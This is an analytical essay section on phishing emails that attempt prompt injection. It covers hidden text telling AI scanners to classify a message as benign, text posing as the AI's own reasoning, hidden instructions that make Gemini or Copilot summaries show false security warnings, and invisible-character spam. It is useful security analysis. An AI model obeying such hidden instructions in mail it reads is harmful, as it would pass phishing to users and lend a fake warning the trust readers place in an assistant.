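Phishers have begun to try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to AI tools in their emails. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, describes a fake password warning sent to Gmail users in August 2025 with what may have been hidden instructions for AI security tools. In a clearer case, the security company StrongestLayer found a fake Booking.com invoice in September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that hidden text in the email instructed a language model to classify it as benign. The email also contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse software that detects an email's language.

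Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, found a more elaborate attempt in a campaign to steal passwords. The extra text imitated technical information from a web browser and was partly written as if it were the AI's own reasoning. Their company Sublime's scanner flagged the emails as malicious. There was plenty of other evidence, including a sender with no previous contact with the targeted company, a link that redirected to a malicious site and an unrelated conversation pasted below the message.

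Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, report that explicit instructions make up less than 1% of the prompt injection the company sees in email. Most of the rest is harmless text hidden from the reader, such as part of an Adidas newsletter or a passage from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the text in their examples gives the model no instructions. This technique is closer to the good-word attack of 2005, aimed at a newer kind of filter.

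The difference between hidden harmless text and commands for an AI matters when companies count attacks. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarizes Barracuda's finding about phishing emails with hidden harmless text. The title could be misread to mean that a million emails contained commands for an AI. Finding hidden text in a million emails also doesn't show that the text got them past a filter.

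When asked whether the hidden text worked, Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work," though he could imagine it succeeding. He had seen a few dozen unique cases that week. His company sells a scanner and can only describe the attacks it noticed, so his account is better evidence that phishers are trying the method than that it always fails.

### When an assistant summarizes the mail

Hidden text in an email can also mislead an AI assistant that summarizes messages. Researchers have shown that it can make Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. The email needs no suspicious link or visible threat, so a filter may find nothing wrong with it, as emailexpert's *AI-Prompted Phishing* explains. Google said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the method at scale.

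The security company Permiso demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot in 2026. Its researcher Andi Ahmeti told Underhill that the false text became much more convincing once it appeared in the assistant's window (*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, 2026). A reader who has learned to distrust strange emails may still trust the assistant's summary of one.

Bertiger and Wescott say that attacks on assistants that manage a whole mailbox are still mostly demonstrations, and they don't expect many real attacks until such assistants are common. This fits the economic argument, because a phisher who sends a million emails gains little from a trick that works only on the few recipients who use a particular assistant, but would gain more if most of them did.

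### Borrowed from research, used as a cheap trick

One campaign shows how an idea can pass from AI security research to spammers. Researchers had drawn attention to a group of invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions to a language model. Microsoft (2026) searched email for these characters to find prompt injection. On 9 February 2026, matching messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and later peaked at 2.37 million.

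The emails Microsoft examined advertised business loans. The sender had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter wouldn't recognize them, as spammers had long done with other invisible characters. The sender had adopted only the part of the research that was easy to use, and the emails contained no instructions for an AI.

The characters don't seem to have worked very well. Microsoft says that other checks, including sender reputation, authentication and its learned classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the characters. The characters also made the campaign easier to find, because legitimate mail rarely contains them. But 1% of 2.37 million messages a day is still 23,700, and the sender kept up the high volume for about three months. The sender also needed about 150 sender domains and accounts at a legitimate email marketing service,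 which a language model can't provide by rewriting text.

Machine-rewritten spam brings practice closer to research in one respect, because spammers now use machine learning routinely. But a spammer can ask a model for a politer email without calculating anything about the filter. Like misspelling, this is an easy trick, though probably a more useful one.

Rewriting with a language model could become part of a more sophisticated attack. A spammer who had a copy of a filter could have a language model write 100 versions of an email, score them on the copy and send the one that looked least like spam. At the price Josten and Weis paid in 2024, the rewriting would cost 17 cents. This would be the kind of systematic attack researchers study, though it wouldn't use gradients. The hard part would be getting a good enough copy of the filter, and none of the campaigns described here is known to have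 used one.
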